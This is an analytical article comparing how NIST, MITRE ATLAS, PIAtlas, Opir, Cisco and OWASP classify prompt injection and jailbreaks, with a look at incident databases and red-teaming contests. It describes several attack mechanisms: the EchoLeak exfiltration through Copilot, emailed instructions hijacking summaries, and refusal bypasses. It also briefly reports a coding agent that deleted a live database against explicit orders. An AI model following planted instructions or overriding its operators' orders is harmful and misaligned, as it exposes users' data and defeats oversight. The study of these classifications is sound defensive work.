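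The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) renamed the first of the two sections "Direct Prompting Attacks" and classified attacks first by who carries them out. Direct prompting attacks come from the system's primary user, while indirect prompt injection comes from a third party. Direct prompt injection became the subset of direct prompting attacks in which malicious commands override trusted instructions, as the trade publication MeriTalk puts it. The edition also added misuse enablement to the goals an attacker may have. Cisco, the network equipment company, gives the example of someone who uses a direct prompting attack to get past a model's defences and obtain harmful output. The cruel message fits this description without being an injection, so the change answers most of Willison's objection.

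The old problem returns in the same edition's index of attacks, which NIST added so that people could define and look up attacks in fine detail. Indirect prompt injection and plain "prompt injection" have separate codes, but jailbreaking has none. The only entry under misuse violations is prompt injection. Anyone filing reports by code therefore has to put the cruel message under prompt injection, much as with the 2023 edition.

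The clerk can avoid the worst of this by also recording the attacker's goal. Prompt injection appears in the index under four goals (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse), always with the same code. That code and the goal of misuse together fairly describe a user's refusal bypass. This doesn't work for attacks by outsiders, because the index lists indirect injection under the first three goals but not under misuse. When the stranger's email puts abuse into a summary, the clerk will probably have to record it as an integrity violation.

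By contrast, the table of contents of the 2023 edition lists "abuse violations" only under indirect attacks. Anyone who treated abuse in one edition and misuse in the next as a single series would see the category shift from attacks by outsiders to attacks by users, and might mistake this for a trend.

The 2025 edition also uses the terms inconsistently. Its discussion of mitigations for jailbreaks refers to "direct prompt injections", and the next section describes jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection. The second usage is defensible, since an outsider's email can also defeat a refusal. But one section then treats a jailbreak as an attack by the primary user and the next treats it as a method available to outsiders, so someone classifying a jailbreak can find support for either heading.

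Neither edition has a category for the overlong summary, because both leave out failures that nobody intended, such as those caused by design flaws. This is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, which NIST never offered as a basis for estimating risk. The 2023 edition describes risk in terms of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, but it leaves quantifying the likelihoods out of its scope.

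On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). The draft has a new series number, SP 2400-102, and uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them in addition to the general one. In its announcement, NIST does not mention any change to the definitions of jailbreaking or prompt injection.

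A second index could help, because an injection against an agent with a mailbox does a different kind of damage from one against a chatbot. It could also create a new source of double counting if the newsletter attack has a code in each index and a clerk enters both. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so someone could still ask for a jailbreak entry.

### MITRE gives jailbreaking its own entry

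MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques people use against AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into stages. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving that goal.

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists jailbreaking separately from prompt injection, although secondary accounts disagree with each other on this point. "LLM Jailbreak" is its own technique, AML.T0054, while direct and indirect injection are numbered as branches of prompt injection, AML.T0051. The entry on self-replicating prompts also distinguishes jailbreaking from injection, since it describes an injection that an attacker can pair with a jailbreak.

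MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines the technique by its outcome. The attacker defeats the model's safety behaviour or guardrails and gets output that the model is supposed to withhold. The attacker can do this with a prompt, or by retraining a model whose weights are public until it stops refusing. Success rates for prompt attacks don't measure the second method, because the retrained model complies without an adversarial prompt. A count of jailbreaks under this definition could include both a user playing with prompts and an "uncensored" model that someone else has posted for download.

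MITRE's *Direct* entry for prompt injection describes an adversary who injects prompts as a user of the model, for example to generate harmful content. The cruel message fits both this entry and the jailbreak entry, so someone classifying it carefully could assign it both numbers. The newsletter is easier to classify, because the *Indirect* entry covers text that arrives through a separate channel, such as a website or database, and may be aimed at an unwitting user. MITRE also mentions a triggered form, which user actions or system events set off. This describes an attack's timing more than its channel, so a planted instruction that waits for the user to do something could be both indirect and triggered.

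Giving one event several labels helps defenders reconstruct how an attack unfolded, for example that the attacker first got text into the mailbox and then overcame a refusal. But adding up the labels and reporting the total as attacks counts the same event more than once. ATLAS also grades its techniques as feasible (extracting a system prompt), demonstrated (self-replicating prompts) or realized (jailbreaking). These grades don't measure frequency, since a technique seen once and a technique seen daily could both be graded as realized.

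### PIAtlas and the missing instruction

In *SoK*, an October 2026 survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis draw the sharpest boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injections of any scheme compared here. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse. They define a prompt injection by how it works: the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. A request that has no trusted instruction to override is therefore not an injection, however it is worded.

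The formal version starts from everything the model reads, which they call the context:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, such as emails and web pages. An attacker places a text x in u (a direct injection) or in some part of d (an indirect injection), and the model produces a response R. The injection works if R achieves the attacker's objective and violates either the rules in s or the user's original intent in u. The attacker looks for the x most likely to succeed. The probability that this x succeeds measures the strongest attack on one objective, so it differs from a success rate averaged over a list of goals.

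The newsletter is a clear case of injection because the shop's line sits in d, the user wanted an ordinary summary in u, and the response served the shop. The overlong summary and Willison's witty gerbil are not injections, because neither involves an attacker.

Whether the request for a cruel email counts as a prompt injection depends on the developer's system prompt. If the prompt only restricts the assistant to email and limits the length of summaries, the user breaks none of the developer's instructions. He attacks only the safety training, so the request is a jailbreak. If the developer adds a line forbidding abusive drafts, the same request also overrides a trusted instruction, which makes it a prompt injection as well. A company that added such a line across all its products would count more prompt injections even if its users typed the same things as before.

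Damianakis and Psounis also relate the terms "jailbreak" and "injection" to the ranking of instructions. Drawing on several companies' documents, they place the model maker's hard rules and safety training in a tier above every system prompt. A jailbreak targets this top tier, while an injection violates the ranking somewhere below it. They caution that the tiers are a summary and not a standard, and that vendors disagree about where to rank the model's own earlier replies.

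Having drawn this boundary, PIAtlas sorts injections by neither attacker nor goal. It sorts them by construction, meaning how the attacker built the text apart from what it requests and how it reaches the model. There are six classes, one for each part of the text that can change the model's decision to comply:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to inspection
- the reason given for complying
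- the situation or role it sets up
- the form of response it demands

The shop's plain command belongs to the first class. If the shop had disguised it as a notice from the email system, it would also belong to the second. The command would belong to the same classes if the user had typed it himself. Each record in the taxonomy separately notes whether the placement was direct or indirect.

To see how often these constructions occur, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack texts and had a language model label 8,663 of them. Among the labeled texts from thirteen benchmarks, the median text combined two classes, and only 38.3% belonged to a single class. The percentages for the six classes therefore add up to well over 100%, and a ranking of classes by frequency does not divide the attacks into separate shares.

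The evidence for the scheme itself is weaker than its size suggests. The model's labels matched the first author's on 300 texts with an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1 for classes. But he helped write the definitions, so the test doesn't show whether an outsider would apply them the same way. The paper also reports that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class. This is partly to be expected, because any text that fails the tests for the other classes goes into the first class by default.

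Damianakis and Psounis say the frequencies depend on what people have released publicly, so they don't describe the attacks that companies face either. English is overrepresented, the indirect attacks skew toward email assistants, and the largest collections, including one of over 40 million attempts, remain private. The boundary with jailbreaks is also less exact in the data than in their definition, because they applied it to whole datasets rather than individual texts. Of the 24 texts they took from one agent benchmark, 20 are jailbreaks aimed at safety training, and Damianakis and Psounis suggest that analysts can drop that source.

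### Two schemes that make room for hierarchy attacks

NIST and MITRE have no entry named after the ranking of instructions, but *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) does. It presents a family of small models that screen text for harmful content, trained on a taxonomy of 996 labels in three levels. The taxonomy has one category for attacks on instruction hierarchy and another for indirect prompt injection, with branches for web pages, documents, emails, calendars, images and code repositories. At least in its category names, it is the closest match to the three kinds of failure.

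One of the filter's tasks, "jailbreak classification", again groups together hierarchy attacks, indirect injection, stolen secrets, misuse of tools, unsafe autonomy and several other categories. Earlier in the same paper, Stepanov and Smechov describe jailbreaks and prompt injection as two separate families. The task can assign several labels to one text, so users can preserve the distinctions by keeping the labels, but a user who records only that the task flagged something has pooled at least three kinds of attack.

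The published scores could mislead a buyer in the same way. Stepanov and Smechov compared eleven filters on twelve safety tests, and the one test named after jailbreaking uses conversations that people had with a public chatbot. On that test, the filters scored between 0.04 and 0.71 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, and the largest Opir model got 0.66. None of the twelve tests covers instructions hidden in emails or web pages, so the 0.66 doesn't measure how well the model catches them, but someone buying an email assistant could take it as the score for everything in the jailbreak task.

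Opir's hierarchy category would probably also miss the overlong summary. The filter reads a prompt, a response or both together. The request "Give me every detail" is innocent, and so is a six-hundred-word reply about a meeting. The failure is visible only to someone who also has the system prompt, which sets a limit of a hundred words. A filter can recognise an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, but it would need the whole context to tell whether one instruction outranked another.

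Cisco went in the opposite direction and merged prompt injection with jailbreaking. The first version of its taxonomy, presented in December 2025 in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* by Chang, Saade and colleagues, kept them apart. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announced a second version that puts both in one top-level category, Goal Hijacking. The company had found the distinction difficult to apply. It expects that five researchers would disagree about the hardest cases, and it argues that forcing a detector to separate heavily overlapping categories lowers label quality and makes detection less reliable.

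This argument works well for a detector, which can decide whether to block a text without identifying the type of attack, and many of the same tricks serve both purposes. But it is a poor reason to merge the counts, because the source of the text and the appropriate defence may still differ, as Cisco itself notes. The second version keeps those distinctions in its lower-level techniques, but they are lost if people report only the top level.

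Cisco also introduced a category for agents that go wrong with no identifiable outside instruction. Its example is a coding agent that deleted a live database during a freeze in July 2025, after people had repeatedly told it to change nothing. There was no attacker and no lower-ranked instruction competing with the order, so the agent disobeyed but did not commit a hierarchy violation in the sense of the email example. If a user, a document or a tool result supplies the new direction, Cisco classes an event as Goal Hijacking. Read literally, this could include the innocent user who wanted every detail.

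The new category, Agentic Autonomy Failures, uses the code OB-002, which meant jailbreaking in the first version. The second version moves jailbreaks to OB-001. A security team that charted OB-002 incidents through 2026 without noticing the change would combine earlier jailbreaks with later agentic autonomy failures in a single trend.

### The same three events under six schemes

The table applies the published definitions to the three events. The developer's system prompt restricts the assistant to email, limits summaries to a hundred words, and contains no rule about abuse.

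| | Cruel message as a play | Newsletter at the top | Overlong summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 edition | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Out of scope |
| NIST, 2025 edition | Direct prompting attack for misuse; "prompt injection" in the index | Indirect prompt injection, integrity | Out of scope |
| MITRE ATLAS | Jailbreak, and arguably direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | No entry |
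| PIAtlas | Jailbreak, so left out | Indirect injection, first class | Not an injection |
| Opir | Harassment, and probably a jailbreak-task label | Indirect prompt injection, email | Probably safe |
| Cisco, second version | Goal Hijacking | Goal Hijacking | Goal Hijacking, if an innocent request counts |

Suppose a company's log of 100 such events contains 60 cruel messages, 30 newsletters and 10 overlong summaries. Under the 2023 edition or the index of the 2025 one, the log has 90 prompt injections. Under ATLAS it has 60 jailbreaks and between 30 and 90 prompt injections, depending on whether the company's clerks also label the cruel messages with the number for direct injection. Under PIAtlas it has 30 injections. A perfect filter running Opir's jailbreak task might report 90 jailbreaks, and under Cisco's second version there are 90 or 100 goal hijackings. A journalist could report either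 90 or 30 prompt injections and cite a reputable source for either number.

Some of these counts are still useful for particular decisions. The email firm from the earlier example needs to know how often strangers' text attacks its assistant. It can get that figure, 30, from either NIST edition, because both separate direct from indirect attacks. It can also get it from ATLAS if the clerks record the branch as well as the technique, but from Cisco's scheme only below the top level. A laboratory that wants to know how often people got past its safety training would do best with the jailbreak count in ATLAS, excluding any models that people had retrained. It could also use the 2025 NIST index if the clerks recorded goals alongside codes, though that count would omit the bypasses that outsiders caused.

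PIAtlas, unlike the other taxonomies, can show whether a test contains enough variety. If every injection in a benchmark is a plain command, a good score is little evidence that a system resists commands disguised as system notices. PIAtlas doesn't help estimate exposure or losses, since a bored user and a thief can construct an attack in the same way.

All six schemes classify attacks or texts whether or not they succeed, so none of their counts can replace a success rate. In two competitions that supplied much of the PIAtlas collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective, so a count of those texts consists almost entirely of failures. Incident logs have the opposite bias because people seldom report attacks that did nothing. Dividing one kind of count by the other would give a meaningless number.

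The ten overlong summaries are missing from nearly every version of the log. For most companies this omission matters little if the assistant only broke a word limit. But if the system prompt told the assistant never to send a message without asking first, and an ordinary request led it to send one anyway, the loss could be as large as in a deliberate attack. To find out how often this happens, a company would have to check its conversations against its system prompts.

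## OWASP's 2026 ranking and the incident counts behind it

Many companies rely on OWASP's top ten and never consult a taxonomy. Respan (2026), a company that sells attack-testing tools, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline even though it has no legal force. Earlier editions were based entirely on practitioners' judgment. For the 2026 edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026), the project also counted incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the list on incident counts alone.

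### How votes and incidents became one ranking

The project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. They built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this was the first time in three years they had enough data to affect the decisions.

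The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted the incidents to have just enough weight to move a category by one tier where the vote and the incident data differ widely.

| Category | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers in 2026 |
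|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Private data reaches an unauthorised channel |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A model, dataset or other component from outside is not what it claims to be |
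| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone corrupts the data or the training |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Requests run up costs or overload the service |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | A person or program relies on a wrong answer |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Hidden instructions or tool descriptions get out |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in the search that selects documents for the model |
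| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote matched the incident count on sensitive information disclosure and largely matched it on excessive agency. The two differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count. Mend.io, another security vendor, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. That doesn't follow from the ranking, because the project counted incidents rather than losses, and a thousand wrong answers may cost less than one stolen customer list.

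The weights show how large a lead prompt injection must have had. Suppose the project scored each category from 0 to 1 in the vote and again in the incident record, then added the two scores with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Prompt injection stays ahead of a rival as long as

lead in the vote > deficit in incidents / 3

The vote has a weight of 0.75 and incidents have a weight of 0.25, so if the rival scores 1 on incidents and prompt injection scores 0.1, prompt injection needs a lead of more than 0.3 in the vote to finish ahead. Prompt injection would not have come first if the project had averaged ranks. A category that came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would have an average rank of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while sensitive information disclosure would average 2 if it came second on both. So the project presumably combined scores, and the voters must have put prompt injection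 well ahead.

Those voters were judging importance rather than frequency. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, said the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Practitioners may know about attacks that never reach a public database, but they may also worry most about the attacks that their employers sell protection against. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind. None of this shows that the vote was wrong, but because it has a weight of 75%, any bias the voters share has a lot of influence on the ranking.

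OWASP's codes change meaning between editions, as Cisco's did. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blog post, reports that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and described it as the latest. Anyone who looked up a code there at the time would have found the old meaning.

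Since December 2025, OWASP has also had a top ten for agents. Respan explains that the older list covers models used as a component of an application, while the newer one covers models that act, with their own tools and memory. An email assistant that only writes summaries falls under the older list, but one that can also send replies probably falls under the newer one. OWASP recommends reading both lists, though adding up incidents from the two would count some twice.

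### What the first entry contains

OWASP's definition of prompt injection is the broadest discussed so far. Respan's summary of the 2026 entry divides it into direct injection, where the user supplies the input, and indirect injection, where the model reads outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. As in the 2025 edition, jailbreaking counts as prompt injection, specifically direct injection meant to make the model violate its safety rules.

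The cruel message written as a play is therefore a direct injection, and the newsletter is an indirect one. The overlong summary seems to qualify too. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* includes input from a legitimate user if it changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, and here the developer wanted a hundred words but got six hundred. Read literally, the definition covers all 100 events in the last section's log.

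A count of jailbreaks as OWASP defines them would still miss some refusal bypasses. For example, if a stranger's email instructs a model to include abuse in its summary, the count would leave that out because the instruction comes from an outside source.

OWASP's main recommendation fits one of the three failures much better than the others. The leaders advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". This is good advice for the newsletter or a thief's email, but taking away the assistant's tools doesn't prevent the cruel message, because the text itself is harmful. A manager who learns that prompt injection is the top risk still doesn't know which of these problems his company has.

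Such a broad definition should also have produced a high incident count, because it covers everything in NIST's two kinds of injection as well as cases where the user meant no harm. Yet few recorded incidents were classified under it, which needs explaining.

### Why so few recorded incidents are injections

OWASP's leaders attribute the low injection count to good defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," they write in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti, which reports that they call this a defence effect, concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

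At least two other explanations would produce the same number. Successful injections may seldom get into public databases, because the victim doesn't notice or the company fixes the flaw quietly. Or they may get in under another name, when a clerk or classifier files a theft of private mail as a disclosure of information and ignores how the thief did it. In this invented example, all three explanations lead to 50 recorded injections:

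| | Strong defence | Under-reporting | Filing by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attempts | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successes in a public database | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Records filed as prompt injection | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The number of victims differs by a factor of twenty. A reader can't tell from OWASP's published ranks and totals which column is closest to the truth, or whether several effects are acting together, which is most likely.

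Other evidence suggests that strong defence is not the full explanation, at least for the model's own defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Two months before the list came out, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In CAISI's tests of an older model, new attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

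Companies can still prevent damage by limiting what a fooled model can reach, and OWASP's leaders may mean this kind of defence. If most companies did this, though, excessive agency should be rare in the incident record too, and it ranks high there. These incidents show that many companies give their models more power than is safe, but they don't prove that injections are getting through, because some had no attacker, as when a coding agent deletes a database by itself.

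Even hard work on a flaw doesn't usually keep new cases out of the databases. Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, but researchers still report new cases all the time because new and careless software keeps appearing. The same should be true of email assistants. Mature security teams may well stop most injections, as OWASP's leaders say, but small companies without such teams also ship products.

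The defence effect is also hard to test, because the leaders could attribute a rise in recorded injections next year to growing danger and a fall to working defences. The same reasoning would apply to improper output handling, for which developers have had established defences much longer, yet that category fell to tenth place. Patel says it fell because the entries above it became more urgent. The project would need a measure of defence that is independent of the incident count to justify treating a low count as evidence of defence in one category but not in another.

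How much weight to give the filing explanation depends on whether each incident could have several labels. ReversingLabs and Respan don't specify this in their accounts of the method. If each incident got exactly one label, prompt injection could have had at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents, or about 9%, because at least ten other categories had as many or more, and eleven categories of 604 would exceed the total. If incidents could have several labels, that limit doesn't apply, and prompt injection might have appeared in a large share of incidents and still come eleventh.

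When each incident gets only one label, filing by consequence is almost unavoidable, because an injection that harms anyone also has a consequence with its own category. An injection is a clean example of its category mainly when it has little effect. OWASP's leaders write of fewer *clean* exploits, which fits this explanation about as well as it fits their own explanation.

An incident can be given several labels without any of them identifying how the attack worked. Claw Times, an online publication, describes a round-up in which OWASP mapped eight incidents from early 2026 to its two lists. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits against Mexican government agencies, and about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data got out. OWASP filed this under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. Anthropic trains Claude to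 refuse to help with break-ins, so the attackers probably had to get past refusals, which OWASP's definition counts as prompt injection, a label missing from the three it applied.

OWASP could check the filing explanation with data it already has, by reading a sample of the records under data disclosure and excessive agency and counting how many involve a planted instruction. Measuring under-reporting would take outside data, such as the reports companies receive privately from researchers and never publish. Testing the defence explanation would require companies to share how many injection attempts they see and how many they stop. Until someone does this work, prompt injection's first place rests on the practitioners' judgment, which may be right but isn't supported by the low incident count.

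### EchoLeak in the records

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much depends on the category an incident is filed under. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that an outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could bring in that email along with private material, and Copilot would follow the outsider's instructions. Its answer then included a web address containing private data. The employee's software opened the address automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and this sent the data to the attacker. The researchers got past Microsoft's existing filter for such emails.

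In June 2025 Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that assigns a number to each known flaw, and other vulnerability databases build on it. The one-sentence entry describes a command injection against AI in Copilot (the mechanism) that lets an attacker disclose information over a network (the consequence).

The newsletter *Prompt Injection: Hacking LLMs in 2026* gives EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The figure comes from CVSS, a standard formula that combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. EchoLeak gets the maximum score for ease because the attacker can work remotely, without an account or any help from the victim. The damage score depends more on the rater's judgment. A rater who considered only the lost secrecy and thought the harm stayed within Copilot would get 7.5 from the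 same formula. Neither score includes how often anyone tries the attack, so a severity score cannot replace exposure in an estimate of expected loss.

At least four of OWASP's 2026 categories fit:

| Category | What fits in EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reached an outsider |
| Excessive agency | Arguably, Copilot could read more than the employee's question required |
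| Improper output handling | Software opened an address in Copilot's answer without checking it |

The 2026 edition makes the last row clearer. Invicti notes that improper output handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch whatever the model's output refers to. McHugh reads EchoLeak as an abuse of legitimate access, which would favour classifying it as excessive agency.

Suppose a database contains 100 flaws like this one. Classifying them by mechanism gives 100 prompt injections, while classifying them by consequence gives 100 disclosures and no injections. Assigning every label that fits gives 100 of each and 400 labels in total. OWASP's leaders are particularly confident in ranking sensitive information disclosure second, because the vote and the incidents agree on it. But if many of those disclosures began with an injection, part of that agreement comes from cases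 that also belong under prompt injection, which ranks first.

It is also doubtful whether EchoLeak should count as an incident. Microsoft said the flaw affected no customers, and it repaired its own servers before publishing the entry, although the newsletter's wording, that the attack "silently exfiltrated" company data, suggests a theft. A vulnerability database lists weaknesses that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A corpus that combines such a database with a record of harm gives EchoLeak the same weight as a real theft.

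### Whether a jailbreak gets a vulnerability entry

Getting a CVE number for a refusal bypass is much harder. The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means exposing secrets, making unauthorised changes or stopping the service. The user who got a cruel message for his colleague did none of these, because he only received the text he asked for.

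The rules could still cover such cases, because they also mention violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", and a model's refusals are arguably such a policy. But the company that makes the product usually decides first, since large companies assign CVE numbers for their own software. Many treat harmful text as a safety matter and handle it separately from security flaws. For example, when OpenAI opened its reward programme for security researchers in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's responses.

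In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publicises security flaws, issued a note on two jailbreaks that worked against chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a tally of such notes, this one would count once, however many products and users it concerned.

A user's attack on an application is more likely to appear in a vulnerability database. CVE-2024-5184 concerns EmailGPT, a small email-writing service. Its users could take over the service with their own prompts and make it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. This is direct prompt injection in the narrow sense, and it easily qualifies as a vulnerability because it exposes confidential information. OWASP's definition puts it in the same category as the cruel message, which is unlikely to be recorded in such a database.

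Even flaws that qualify may be missing. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015), from the rival database OSVDB, criticizes a news story about a surge in SQL injection for relying on data from CVE, which does not promise to cover every public disclosure. The gaps are worse for online services, because a company that repairs a flaw on its own servers leaves customers with nothing to install and so has little practical reason to publish anything. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even in such cases, and EchoLeak has one partly for that reason. The same flaw in another company's assistant might have left no public trace. A company that discloses many flaws therefore looks worse in the count than one that fixes them without disclosing them.

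### What reaches the incident databases

Databases of harm have nearly the opposite bias. ReversingLabs describes OWASP's second source only as an AI-harm database. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. People submit news articles and other public reports, and editors decide whether they describe a new incident or belong with an existing one. An event generally appears there only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI, publishes an account, and submits that account.

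Embarrassing refusal bypasses are fairly likely to be counted under these conditions. The strangers who made a recruitment company's bot threaten the president did it in public and had good reason to show off the results. The cruel message might be counted if the colleague complains to a newspaper. The newsletter is very unlikely to be counted, because its victim probably won't notice anything wrong. A well-executed theft of private mail is just as hard to notice, and a company that discovers one may not know that its assistant was involved, or may not want to say so.

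Hierarchy violations are recorded only if they cause spectacular damage, so a summary that runs too long is left out. Famous companies and English-speaking countries also get more coverage, so volunteers find their failures more easily. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how common a failure is, though a single entry can still show that it is possible.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies the reports in the AI Incident Database. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a language model to assign each incident a type of risk, a cause and a severity of harm. This makes hundreds of uneven news stories much easier to search and compare. The tracker can't include incidents that nobody submitted, and its severity ratings are based only on what the reports contain. If the first articles about a leak mention ten victims and the final number is ten thousand,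 the rating may be too low.

The tracker's categories also divide the three failures along different lines. They come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which has separate headings for compromised privacy, attacks on the security of AI systems, toxic content and several kinds of malicious use. A theft like the one EchoLeak made possible fits under both privacy and security. A refusal bypass could go under toxic content or malicious use, depending on what the user did with the text. Counting injections or jailbreaks therefore requires going back to the reports. A rise in the yearly total may be due to more failures, more people using AI, more interest from journalists or more diligent volunteers.

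The two kinds of database include different failures, so the makeup of a combined corpus depends heavily on how much comes from each. Suppose prompt injections make up 15% of the records in a vulnerability database and 1% of those in a harm database. Injections make up 12.2% of the combined corpus if 80% of it comes from the vulnerability database, but 5.2% if only 30% does. Prompt injection could therefore drop several places in the ranking because the project found a larger harm database, even if attackers and defenders behaved no differently.

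## Red-teaming competitions that mix direct and indirect attacks

Incident databases contain almost nothing about attacks that failed. Red-teaming competitions, in which many people attack AI systems for prizes, provide some of the missing data because the organisers log every attempt. Researchers can use these logs to calculate a success rate for human attackers. But the best-known rates combine several kinds of attack, and all the rates depend on the competition's rules and prizes.

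### HackAPrompt

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early contest with ten challenges. Each challenge provided a developer's prompt with a gap for the user's text, such as an instruction to translate a sentence into Spanish. Contestants had to fill the gap so that the model either printed "I have been PWNED" or revealed a hidden key. They could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or the open model FlanT5-XXL. About 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote over 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500 in prizes. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

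The paper groups prompt injection and jailbreaking together as "prompt hacking". Schulhoff later stopped treating jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He explained in a Learn Prompting post that he had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the paper, and that he now considered the ones he used too simple. The current version of the paper defines prompt injection as overriding a prompt's original instructions with the user's input, and jailbreaking as getting a model to do or say unintended things through prompting. The second definition still includes the first, since developers don't intend users to override their instructions.

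The old definition, which treats jailbreaking as one kind of prompt injection, affects what can be concluded from the data. The organisers chose a harmless phrase so that a program could check the result and nobody had to produce anything dangerous. They counted forcing a model to print this phrase as a form of generating harmful information, reasoning that anyone who can make a model print an arbitrary phrase may also be able to make it print abuse. The old definition makes that inference easy. But laboratories don't train models to refuse to say "I have been PWNED", so the obstacles were the developer's instructions and, in some challenges, input filters.

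The 600,000 prompts are therefore evidence about direct prompt injection, as when a user gets an email assistant to write a school essay. They provide little evidence about how often people can get past a refusal. They provide even less about instructions in strangers' emails, because every contestant wrote prompts as the user.

Even for direct injection, success rates differed greatly between the contest's playground, where contestants could test prompts before submitting them, and its leaderboard. In the playground, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of 41,596 on the leaderboard. The playground prompts include everyone's failed experiments, while the leaderboard prompts had largely been refined already. The combined success rate of 13% is therefore a poor estimate for either set.

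### The 2025 contest and its 12.7%

Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing, ran a larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The contestants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each agent had simulated tools and a system prompt with rules, and each scenario specified a rule violation that contestants had to try to cause.

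In a direct scenario, the contestant chatted with the agent as its user, for example to get a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's record. In an indirect scenario, the contestant wrote text into a tool result. In one of these, a calendar assistant looked up local events, and the contestant tried to make it delete the user's appointments by planting text in an event's description.

The overall success rate was 12.7%, which The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reported as the average. Zou and colleagues also give separate rates for the two kinds of attack:

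| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Pursuing a harmful goal against its rules | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All types together | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

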